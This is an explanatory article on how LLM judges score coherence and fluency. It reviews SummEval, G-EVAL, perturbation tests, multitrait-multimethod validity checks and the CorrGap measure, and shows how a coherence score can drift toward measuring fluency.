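# Goodhart-style drift in automated evaluation: how a score for coherence comes to measure fluency

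## What are coherence and fluency, and how does a machine score them?

Automated text evaluation is the use of software to grade writing, most often writing produced by another program. The grader is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it tends to give each text separate scores for qualities such as coherence, fluency and relevance. Developers use the scores to compare systems, pick the best of several outputs and train new models. A score can, however, track a related quality that is easier to detect. For instance, a "coherence" score might drop for bad spelling but hardly change when sentences are in the wrong order. If developers then select or train systems on that score, it can become a steadily worse measure of coherence. This is Goodhart-style drift, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities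 tend to break down once policymakers rely on them.

A small example keeps the two qualities apart. Here is a short news item:

> The council closed the old bridge in March after an engineer found cracks in two of its piers. Repairs took eleven weeks. During that time, buses went round by the ring road. On 4 June the bridge reopened, and the first bus crossed it at six in the morning.

The same item with its sentences in another order:

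> During that time, buses went round by the ring road. On 4 June the bridge reopened, and the first bus crossed it at six in the morning. Repairs took eleven weeks. The council closed the old bridge in March after an engineer found cracks in two of its piers.

Every sentence is exactly as good as it was, but "During that time" now refers to nothing, and the bridge reopens before anyone has closed it. The text has lost coherence and kept its fluency. Misspelling does the reverse:

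> The counsil closed the old brige in March after an enginer found craks in two of its piers. Repares took eleven weeks. During that time, buses went round by the ring rode. On 4 June the bridge reopenned, and the frist bus crossed it at six in the morning.

Here the story still runs in order, and only the individual sentences have got worse.

### The SummEval definitions

Much of the research on scoring coherence and fluency takes its definitions and human ratings from one dataset of news summaries, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). *SummEval* defines coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences" and fluency as "the quality of individual sentences". Under its longer definitions, a coherent summary builds from sentence to sentence into a body of information about a topic, and a fluent one has no formatting problems, capitalisation errors or plainly ungrammatical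 sentences. *SummEval* has two more dimensions, or qualities that each get their own score: consistency, which is factual agreement with the source article, and relevance, which is the selection of important content from it. A dimension's criterion is the name and written definition that raters apply to it.

The ratings cover 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on all four dimensions, giving 12,800 sets of scores. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in a senior thesis. Their agreement after the first round was poor, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then reviewed the scores on which they differed most, while looking at one another's ratings, and agreement rose to 0.71. The crowd's average scores showed almost no correlation with the experts',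 and Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert scores to test automatic metrics.

The experts gave some real summaries much higher scores for one quality than for the other. Several systems summarised a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One summary had unclear pronouns and muddled facts, and the experts gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.7 for coherence. Another repeated a word ("caught on camera camera camera") and got 1.7 for fluency and 3.3 for coherence. Even the reference summaries that came with the articles average 4.79 for fluency and 3.26 for coherence. Many of them are bullet points that the dataset's makers joined into a paragraph, so they somewhat resemble the second bridge text.

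### What goes into an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score texts. It takes a text, a criterion and a scale, and returns a score. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) (NLG is natural language generation) was an early trial that gave ChatGPT prompts specifying the task, such as summarisation, and the aspect to score, such as relevance. Most prompts since then have taken one of three forms.

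The simplest kind of prompt just asks for a number. For example, the coherence prompt in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) gives the model an article and a summary, defines coherence in a sentence, and asks for a rating from 1 to 5. The best-known version, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Its prompt contains SummEval's definition of coherence word for word, then a list of evaluation steps that the model generated from that definition, then the article and the summary, and finally a form with room for only a score.

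Liu and colleagues had noticed that models nearly always answer in whole numbers and often favour one of them, such as 3, so that many summaries tie. They therefore weighted each possible score *s* by the probability *p(s)* that the model assigns to it:

score = Σ *p(s)* × *s*

If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a 2, 0.6 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4, the summary scores 3.2.

In a second form, the model writes an analysis before it scores. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, asked ChatGPT for a one-sentence reason and then a score. Because the reason may be wrong, they also tried a multiple-choice version in which each score has a fixed description and the model only picks a letter.

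The third form is a checklist. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces the 1-to-5 scale with yes/no questions, such as whether all the words in a sentence are spelled correctly. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. Anyone who doubts the score can check which questions got a "no", which a single rating of 2 doesn't show. But every question carries the same weight, so if 5 of 20 coherence questions are really about grammar, a quarter of the coherence score measures grammar.

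### Checking a judge against people

Researchers usually validate a judge by checking whether its scores correlate with people's scores for the same texts. For example, they might have the judge score five summaries that three people have already rated for coherence, then see whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

| Summary | People's mean coherence score | Judge's coherence score | Misspelled words |
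|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4.0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3.3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2.3 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 1.7 | 1 | 8 |

Spearman's correlation compares the two rank orders. With *d* for the difference between a summary's two ranks and *n* for the number of summaries, and as long as there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The judge put B above A but otherwise followed the people's order, so two summaries are each off by one rank and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order in both columns and one is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Pearson's correlation, also common, uses the scores themselves and measures how close they come to a straight line. On all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

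Real judges reach correlations well below 0.9. In 2023, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to reach a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with the expert coherence scores in SummEval and 0.51 with the fluency scores, which was better than earlier metrics. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Lee and colleagues tested twelve judges, all models from around 2024, with three prompting methods. The correlations, averaged over the four dimensions, ranged from 0.16 to 0.55.

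A program can correlate highly with people's coherence scores without measuring coherence. Ranked from fewest misspellings to most, using the last column of the table, the summaries are in the order B, A, C, D, E, the same as the judge's ranking. A program that only counts misspelled words would therefore get the same 0.9 for "coherence", since the well-organised texts among these five are also the well-spelled ones. Suppose we add a sixth summary, F, with perfect spelling and shuffled sentences, and the three people give it 1.0. The spelling counter ranks F first, and the counter's correlation with the coherence scores falls to 0.09.

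SummEval has real examples of a metric correlating with a quality it doesn't measure. ROUGE-1 is an old metric that counts the single words a summary shares with a set of reference summaries. It ignores word order, so a sentence and a scrambled copy of it get the same score, but across the systems in SummEval its Kendall correlation with the experts' fluency scores is 0.52. Summary length has a correlation of 0.43 with factual consistency, though length doesn't show whether a summary is accurate. Some systems were better than others, or copied more from the article, and several features of their output changed together. A correlation on one dimension shows that the judge's score moved with people's scores for that dimension on those texts, but not which feature of the text changed the judge's score.

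Human scores are also an imperfect standard. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, argue that fluent prose sways how human raters judge other qualities. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of multilingual summarisation, mentions earlier trials in which annotators using SummEval's four dimensions barely agreed with one another.

### Choosing, wording and scoring

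Before a text can be scored, someone has to choose the dimensions and describe each one in words, and a machine can do any of these three jobs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model nearly all of this work. The model receives a user's instruction to a chatbot and writes its own checklist for judging the answer, normally with two to eight questions. The questions cover whatever the instruction asks for or "generally sensible criteria" for the subject.

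| Pipeline | Chooses the dimensions | Writes the criteria | Gives the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings by Fabbri and colleagues | People | People | People |
| G-EVAL, by Liu and colleagues | People | People, with evaluation steps from a model | Model |
| CheckEval, by Lee and colleagues | People, including the sub-dimensions | People write the first questions; a model adds more and filters them | Model |
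| Checklist prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* | Model | Model | Model |

A model proposes, words and applies the criteria in the bottom row, and no person chooses among them. In CheckEval, people propose the criteria down to the level of sub-dimensions, which are narrower qualities within a dimension, such as grammar within fluency. Lee and colleagues had found that models left to produce sub-dimensions and questions by themselves often strayed from the benchmark's definitions. For example, the models conflated coherence and fluency, which means scoring one by evidence that belongs to the other.

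Writing the evaluation steps can change which quality is scored, even after people have chosen and defined it. In G-EVAL, people supplied the definition of coherence and GPT-4 generated the steps for scoring it. Those steps include a check on whether the summary "covers the main topic and key points" of the article, which is relevance under SummEval's definitions. The newer *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) at least makes the division of labour visible by splitting its pipeline into a generator that writes the questions, a refiner that revises them and a scorer that applies them. Any generator can feed the same scorer.

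### How common the judges are, and how often anyone checks them

LLM judges became common in about three years. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers published at four computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 papers on the most common tasks in open-ended text generation. LLM judges appear in less than 1% of these papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. After controlling for year, task and venue, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as the rest to report human evaluation too, so LLM judges have not simply replaced human evaluation.

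Validation has not kept up with the use of LLM judges. Of the 679 papers that used one, 254 (37.4%) compared its scores with human scores. Another 179 had both kinds of scores but reported no comparison, although in about three quarters of these the judge and the people had rated at least one of the same qualities. Of all the papers from 2025, 16% reported a comparison, which is about a third of those that used a judge. These counts depend on models that extracted the data from the papers, but the models agreed with human readers on 95% of one sample about whether a paper used an LLM judge, and on 89% of another about whether it validated one.

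Yang and colleagues took the results of the checks from 70 papers that people had read, because automatic extraction lost most of the tables. Judges' scores correlated moderately well with human scores for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median correlation was about 0.4 or lower, and the correlations varied widely from paper to paper.

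## Which scores fall when only one quality is damaged?

A perturbation test can show which feature of a text changed a judge's score, which a correlation cannot do. A researcher damages one quality of a good text, has the judge score both versions, and checks which scores changed. The shuffled and misspelled versions of the bridge story are perturbations of this kind.

The test has two halves. The score for the damaged quality should fall, which researchers call directional expectation. Scores for unrelated qualities should stay the same, which they call invariance. Suppose the original bridge story gets 5 for coherence and 5 for fluency. A good judge might give the shuffled version 2 for coherence and 5 for fluency, and the misspelled version 5 for coherence and 2 for fluency. A judge that still gives the shuffled version 5 for coherence fails on directional expectation, and one that gives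 the misspelled version 3 for coherence fails on invariance. Over *N* texts, the result for each dimension is the average fall in its score:

average fall = Σ (score of original − score of damaged version) / *N*

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues proposed both checks in 2020 for language software in general, and other researchers later applied them to judges.

### Eighteen kinds of damage

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran both halves of the test on eleven dimensions. They read about 300 papers to collect the definitions in common use, then arranged the dimensions in a tree:

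- overall quality
  - readability
    - fluency
      - grammaticality
    - coherence
    - simplicity
  - adequacy (the text has the content that the task requires)
    - informativeness
    - faithfulness (the source supports the content)
      - non-contradiction
      - non-hallucination (nothing in the text goes beyond the source)

According to the tree, damage to a dimension should lower its own score and the scores of the dimensions above it, and no others. A spelling mistake, for instance, should lower a text's scores for grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, and leave the other seven unchanged. Sentences in the wrong order should lower the scores for coherence, readability and overall quality.

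| Dimension to damage | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Repetition; awkward passives; inverted phrases |
| Grammaticality | Wrong verb forms; exchanged words; spelling mistakes |
| Coherence | Wrong connectives; exchanged sentences |
| Simplicity | Uncommon phrases; complex sentences |
| Informativeness | Abridgement; vaguer words; deleted sentences |
| Non-hallucination | Unsupported details; an unsupported extra sentence |
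| Non-contradiction | Different entities; conflicting facts; negation |

In one example, a man wants to buy a tablet, gets advice about brands and plans to phone a friend. Swapping the first and last sentences puts the phone call first and the wish for a tablet last. The spelling version keeps the original order and contains the misspellings "wantts" and "kno".

Hu and colleagues applied all 18 perturbations to 1,000 texts: 200 news summaries, 200 summaries of chat dialogues, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of small tables of facts. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned on 100,000 evaluations by GPT-4. Each judge wrote a short analysis and then a rating from 1 to 5, and the final score was the average of ten ratings. GPT-3.5 gave the undamaged texts around 5 on every dimension, so a score could fall by about 4 points at most. GPT-4 was expensive to run,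 so it judged only a fifth of the texts.

Forty annotators checked the perturbations by comparing the original and damaged versions side by side and deciding which was better on a given dimension, or whether the two were equally good. With the most detailed definitions, their most common answer matched the tree's prediction for 94.4% of the 198 combinations of perturbation and dimension.

### What lowered the coherence score

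These are the average falls in GPT-3.5's scores, again with the most detailed definitions:

| Perturbation | Coherence | Fluency | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connectives | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Exchanged sentences | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Wrong verb forms | 0.98 | 2.43 | 2.97 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.16 | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Exchanged words | 1.74 | 2.97 | 3.36 |
| Negation | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
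| Different entities | 1.91 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.91 | 2.80 | 2.78 |

Swapping sentences lowered the coherence score by 0.15 points, while spelling mistakes lowered it by 1.16 and swapping words by 1.74. The definition of coherence in GPT-3.5's prompt included "inter-sentence causal and temporal dependencies", so the criterion can't explain this difference. Swapping sentences even lowered the fluency score slightly more than the coherence score, although every sentence was as fluent as before.

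GPT-3.5 kept the dimensions somewhat separate. Spelling mistakes lowered grammaticality by 3.65 points, about three times the fall in coherence, and lowered non-hallucination by only 0.48. The coherence score was flawed, though, because it responded to bad grammar and barely to bad order. Informativeness had a similar problem, since deleting sentences lowered it by just 0.11.

Contradictions with the source had the broadest effect. Conflicting facts lowered all eleven scores by at least 2.5 points, including grammaticality and simplicity, which don't depend on the source. Different entities lowered every score by more than 1.5. Negation also lowered every score, but by at most 0.61. Other factual problems had narrower effects. When Hu and colleagues added details that the source didn't support, non-hallucination fell by 2.17 and grammaticality by only 0.41.

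GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on directional expectation and worse on invariance. It reacted more strongly to damage, but grammatical errors and contradictions also lowered more of its scores for unrelated qualities. Negation lowered GPT-4's overall-quality scores by 1.93, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5, and deleted sentences lowered them by 0.77, compared with 0.10. Exchanged sentences lowered GPT-4's scores by only 0.21, the smallest fall for any of the 18 perturbations, while spelling mistakes lowered them by 2.64. Prometheus did worst on both tests and hardly distinguished the dimensions. Rewording the criteria, or telling the judges explicitly to stick to them, made little difference.

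*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites these results as a reason to doubt the judges' discriminant validity. Measures of different qualities have discriminant validity when their scores are no more correlated than the qualities themselves.

### Weak points in the test

Some perturbations may damage two qualities. If a misspelling makes a name unrecognisable, readers may lose the link between two sentences, so a small fall in the coherence score would be fair. A changed fact can make a text contradict itself, and the detailed definition of coherence includes "semantic consistency". The annotators generally thought that spelling mistakes and conflicting facts left coherence intact, but they compared versions of only four source texts, one from each collection. They also said only which version was better, not by how much, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.15 or the 1.16.

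Swapping sentences may also do little harm to some texts. A description of a table might list three facts about an airport that read equally well in any order. This probably reduces the average fall, but it can't explain most of the gap. Even if the swap did no harm in half of the texts, the average fall in the other half would be only 0.3. Hu and colleagues also report the same kinds of failure in all four tasks.

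GPT-4 produced 14 of the 18 perturbations, working from ten handwritten examples of each, and wrote or revised 800 of the 1,000 originals. The central comparison doesn't depend on GPT-4's skill at damaging one quality at a time, because simple rules swapped sentences and words and inserted the spelling mistakes. But GPT-4 wrote the contradictions, and a rewrite that was supposed to change one fact may have changed more.

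The age of the judges is a bigger limitation. Hu and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023, and Prometheus was built on Llama 2. Their figures are good evidence about those models, but not conclusive evidence about how a judge from 2026 scores coherence.

### Perturbation tests since 2025

At least one newer system seems much less sensitive to spelling. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM-based system for scoring written responses by corrupting more and more of their characters. The average score hardly changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong, when a person can barely read the text, and small effects appeared at 35%. This test doesn't show that the score would fall if an argument were out of order.

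In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) tested both kinds of damage on two open judges, Themis and a later version of Prometheus, using eight perturbations that included misspelling and reordering clauses or sentences. Themis's ratings settled at 2 out of 5 for summaries with swapped entities or negations, 4 for those with tense errors, and 3 for the rest, including both misspelled and reordered summaries. Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs whose rating had changed, so their figures show how harshly Themis rated a reordered summary when it responded to the damage, and leave out the cases in which it didn't. Themis's apparent advantage over GPT-3.5 may therefore not be real.

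Several other tests concentrate on the damage itself:

- *YESciEval* (2025) damages answers to science questions one criterion at a time, with a subtle and an extreme version of each. To make an answer less relevant, for example, it adds sentences from a related paragraph or a piece of sports news. A judge's score should fall further for the sports news, which gives a rough check on the size of a fall as well as its direction.
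- *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) uses six perturbations for titles and six for summaries, and compares the average change in score across languages.
- *BabelJudge* (2026) shuffles sentences to test whether a judge responds to lost coherence. None of its other four perturbations involves spelling, so it can't repeat the comparison that GPT-3.5 failed.

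For *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) prompted a Llama model to worsen 26 good English exam answers on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, and two trained raters checked each result. For each criterion, the researchers found the pattern of activity inside a scoring model that separated the good answers from the damaged ones, then added that pattern back while the model was scoring. If a model scored the criteria separately, the grammar pattern should restore the score of an answer with damaged grammar much better than the vocabulary pattern does. The advantage was only about 2% of the effect. All 25 scoring models were fairly small, with up to about 10 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions, so they differ a good deal from the judges most developers use.

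### Why invariance and sensitivity need each other

A score that never changes is perfectly invariant to spelling, and useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two properties of every judge:

- invariance, *S*: how often the judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't change it
- construct sensitivity, *R*: how often the verdict changes after an edit that should change it (the "construct" is the quality that the judge is supposed to measure)

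A judge that gives every text the same verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Both are worthless, but the first would look perfect if we measured only *S*, and the second if we measured only *R*. Averaging the two values doesn't help, because both judges average 0.5. GPT-3.5's coherence score was weak on both measures, since it dropped when a text had spelling mistakes and hardly changed when sentences were swapped.

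Differences in strictness make judges harder to compare. Most judges can give a grade, and someone has to choose the cut-off that turns grades into verdicts. Moving the cut-off can raise *R* while lowering *S*, so a worse judge can appear more sensitive just because its cut-off is more favourable. Chen and colleagues applied the cut-offs themselves and compared the judges at settings where each had an *S* of at least 0.90.

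The quality being tested was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. In the claim "The filter may reduce lead levels in older houses", changing "older houses" to "all houses" widens the scope, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" makes the claim stronger. Either edit should change the verdict if the evidence supports only the original claim. Edits to formatting, formality or clause order should leave the verdict unchanged.

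Their design avoids some of the weak points in the earlier test. The models that wrote the edits, the models that checked them and the judges came from different families. Three people then read all 478 edited pairs and decided whether one version claimed more than the evidence allowed. Any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept only the edits that a majority said had worked as intended, and dropped whole categories on which the annotators disagreed too much. That left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't.

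On average, the seven judges kept their verdict after about 95% of the harmless edits (*S* = 0.945), but changed it after about 32% of the edits that should have changed it (*R* = 0.319).

| Judge | *S* | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
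| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

All seven judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength, with averages of 0.383 and 0.262. They were worst at spotting the removal of a hedge such as "may", which changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

These results are about exaggerated claims, and a judge might do better or worse on coherence. The seven judges are mostly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models of 2026 could be more sensitive. The invariance figure probably makes the judges look better than they are. Chen and colleagues had planned two kinds of edit that make a sentence longer, but the annotators couldn't agree that these were harmless, so *S* doesn't cover the known bias towards longer answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, gave the same item the same grade only 41% of the time when asked again.

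Two claims in the paper need correcting. According to the abstract, scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the results section lists that experiment as not yet measured. Chen and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured sensitivity in judges before. But Hu and colleagues had tested directional expectation two years earlier, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs edits that reverse a text's meaning with edits that preserve it. *MAWILE* (2026) lists another precedent, a 2024 test called FBI that inserts known flaws into answers. The paper's new contribution is a way to report the two properties together, using edits that people have checked.

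A judge can also fail to respond when the criterion changes and the text stays the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria for marking the answers. A small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, so the verdict should always have reversed. It reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from LLaMA. Some of the failures may be due to the rewriting, which was only spot-checked by hand. Even so, these rates are so low that the judge must often have reached its verdict without using the content of the criterion.

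### Labels that surface form can predict

Ordinary validation can miss all of this if the human labels depend on surface features. Chen and colleagues tested for this in public datasets used to check judges, where each label marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They trained simple programs to predict the labels from features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. They left out the prompt, so the predictions could not take into account whether an answer addressed it.

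Guessing would get 50% right. The programs got 54.7% on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. Chen and colleagues report a range of 55% to 67% across five public datasets, but it covers only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers singly and has no pairs. Short strings of characters also carry a little of the content, so "surface form alone" is slightly too strong. Still, a judge could agree with these labels more often than chance without assessing the quality they are meant to record.

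Removing the most obvious clue doesn't always help. RewardBench was designed so that the better answer wouldn't be longer than the worse one, and a preference for length wouldn't raise a score. But in the published data, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, which came closest to chance, deliberately varies style and includes every pair of answers at three levels of style.

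## How closely do the scores move together on ordinary texts?

The damage in a perturbation test may be cruder than the faults in ordinary texts, which tend to be mild and often occur together. To find out whether a judge's coherence scores reflect fluency on ordinary texts, researchers compare its scores for both qualities with people's scores for both. If the judge's coherence scores follow people's fluency scores more closely than people's coherence scores, they are probably measuring fluency.

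### Two qualities, scored in two ways

Psychologists have had the same problem with tests of traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test should agree with other ways of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) but not agree too closely with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). One of their examples is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike analysed in 1936. Three of its parts correlated less with one another, on average, than with parts of a test of ordinary mental ability, so there was little reason to think it measured a separate trait.

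Campbell and Fiske's tool for checking both kinds of validity is the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put the correlations between all the measures in one table. For an LLM judge, the traits are the dimensions and the methods are human scoring and machine scoring. Here is an invented example:

| | People: coherence | People: fluency | Judge: coherence | Judge: fluency |
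|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: coherence | (0.90) | | | |
| People: fluency | 0.40 | (0.85) | | |
| Judge: coherence | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.95) | |
| Judge: fluency | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.85 | (0.95) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent each set of scores is with itself. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for the rest:

1. Scores for the same dimension from different methods should clearly correlate. Here the values are 0.50 for coherence and 0.65 for fluency, which is reasonable.
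2. Those values should be higher than the correlations between different dimensions from different methods. The judge's coherence score fails, because it has a correlation of 0.60 with people's fluency scores and only 0.50 with their coherence scores. Its fluency score passes.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different dimensions from the same method. The judge's own two scores have a correlation of 0.85, so both fail.
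4. The dimensions should be related in the same pattern whichever method is used. This needs at least three dimensions, since two give only one pair.

The correlation of 0.85 between the judge's fluency and coherence scores might mean that the judge confuses the two qualities, or that the fluent texts in this collection really are the coherent ones. People's scores for the same texts have a correlation of only 0.40, which suggests that the judge is confusing them. Campbell and Fiske call the part of a score that comes from the measurement method rather than the trait "method variance".

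Researchers validated the first LLM judges mainly by the first requirement, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* points out.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the matrix's raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error, and that the original guidelines include no significance tests. Error lowers correlations, so two measures can't correlate by more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If people's coherence scores had a reliability of 0.5 and the judge's had 0.8, the two could correlate at no more than about 0.63, even if the judge measured exactly the right quality. Noisy human scores could therefore make a judge fail the second requirement unfairly.

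### GPT-4's matrix in 2023

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, built such a matrix for SummEval, using its expert scores and G-Eval with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are the figures for coherence and fluency with GPT-4:

| | Experts: coherence | Experts: fluency | G-Eval: coherence | G-Eval: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: coherence | (0.98) | | | |
| Experts: fluency | 0.46 | (0.97) | | |
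| G-Eval: coherence | 0.65 | 0.75 | (0.98) | |
| G-Eval: fluency | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.71 | (0.97) |

GPT-4's coherence score correlated more strongly with the experts' fluency scores than with their coherence scores, and its fluency score correlated more strongly with their coherence scores than with their fluency scores. Both scores fail the second and third requirements. GPT-4's coherence score correlated at 0.75 with the experts' relevance scores and at 0.90 with its own relevance score. GPT-3.5's coherence and fluency scores correlated at 0.87.

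Xiao and colleagues calculated these figures by averaging each system's scores over 100 articles, then correlating the averages across 17 systems (one more than Fabbri and colleagues count), so the figures compare systems rather than individual summaries. Seventeen systems make 136 pairs, and the difference between a Kendall's tau of 0.65 and one of 0.75 is about seven pairs ranked in a different order. Seven pairs are weak evidence that GPT-4's coherence score measured fluency better than it measured coherence. The safer conclusion is that the score didn't separate the two, and even that applies only to models that developers have long since replaced.

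### Good texts are good in several ways

The raw correlation between coherence and fluency scores can make a judge look worse than it is. Better systems tend to write texts that are both more fluent and more coherent, so even a perfect judge's scores for the two qualities would be correlated. The experts' scores have a correlation of 0.46.

They can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose the "coherence" score is 70% coherence and 30% fluency, with both qualities on the same scale and equally spread out. If the two qualities correlate at 0.46, the judge's score will have a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with coherence and 0.71 with fluency. The judge easily passes the second requirement, although fluency makes up almost a third of its score.

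Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, make this second objection to the analysis by Xiao and colleagues. They want to measure inter-dimension dependence, the extent to which a text's quality on other dimensions influences a judge's score on the target dimension. In one of their examples, Llama 3.3 70B was supposed to rate a summary's relevance, but its analysis included a criticism of coherence, that the summary is "somewhat disjointed and lacks a clear narrative flow".

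### How CorrGap works

Li and Chaturvedi's measure, CorrGap, relies on texts that are good in some respects and bad in others. A judge that confuses fluency with coherence will still give a sensible coherence score to a summary that has both, but it will score a fluent, badly organised summary too high. It should therefore be less accurate on these mixed texts than on texts that are equally good or bad in every respect.

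With coherence as the target dimension, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Convert every human score to a percentile among all the texts. Raw scores aren't comparable, because a 4 might be a good score for coherence and a poor one for fluency.
2. For each text *t*, find the difference Δ between its coherence percentile and the average of its percentiles on the other dimensions:

   Δ(*t*) = | coherence percentile − mean of the other percentiles |

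3. Take all the texts with the same human coherence score. Put the half with the larger differences in the high-variance group and the rest in the low-variance group. Repeat for every possible score.
4. In each group, correlate the judge's coherence scores with people's.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two correlations:

   CorrGap = | corr(low-variance group) − corr(high-variance group) |

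Splitting the texts within each human score keeps the comparison fair, because correlations depend partly on how widely the scores are spread. If most texts in one group had a coherence score of 3 while the other group ranged from 1 to 5, the correlations could differ even for a judge that did not confuse the dimensions.

A small example has ten texts and two dimensions, coherence and fluency. People gave two texts a 1, two a 2, and so on up to 5, so the scores correspond to the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. The judge does not separate the two dimensions at all, so its "coherence" score is the average of coherence and fluency.

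| Text | People's coherence | People's fluency | Δ | Group | Judge's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | Low | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 60 | High | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | Low | 2 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 60 | High | 3.5 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 | Low | 3 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 40 | High | 2 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 0 | Low | 4 |
| H | 4 | 2 | 40 | High | 3 |
| I | 5 | 5 | 0 | Low | 5 |
| J | 5 | 3 | 40 | High | 4 |

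In the low-variance group, the judge puts all five texts in the right order, so Kendall's tau is 1. In the high-variance group, it orders seven of the ten pairs correctly and reverses three, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. CorrGap is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, or 60 on Li and Chaturvedi's scale, which multiplies by 100. Over all ten texts, the judge's coherence scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with people's, which would look good in an ordinary validation.

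CorrGap is an absolute difference, so chance will usually put it a little above zero, even for an independent judge. Li and Chaturvedi therefore use a permutation test. They split the texts at random 1,000 times, still within each human score, and call the real gap significant if fewer than 5% of the random splits produce one at least as large (p < 0.05).

CorrGap doesn't measure accuracy. A judge that gave random scores would have correlations near zero in both groups, and so a gap near zero. An inaccurate judge can also have a lower CorrGap than an accurate one because its correlation has less room to fall.

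### Ten models on four datasets

Li and Chaturvedi used four datasets with human scores on several dimensions:

| Dataset | Texts | Number of texts | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | News summaries | 1,600 | 4 |
| Topical-Chat | Replies in conversations | 360 | 4 |
| Hanna | Short stories | 1,056 | 6 |
| OpinSummEval | Summaries of reviews | 140 | 4 |

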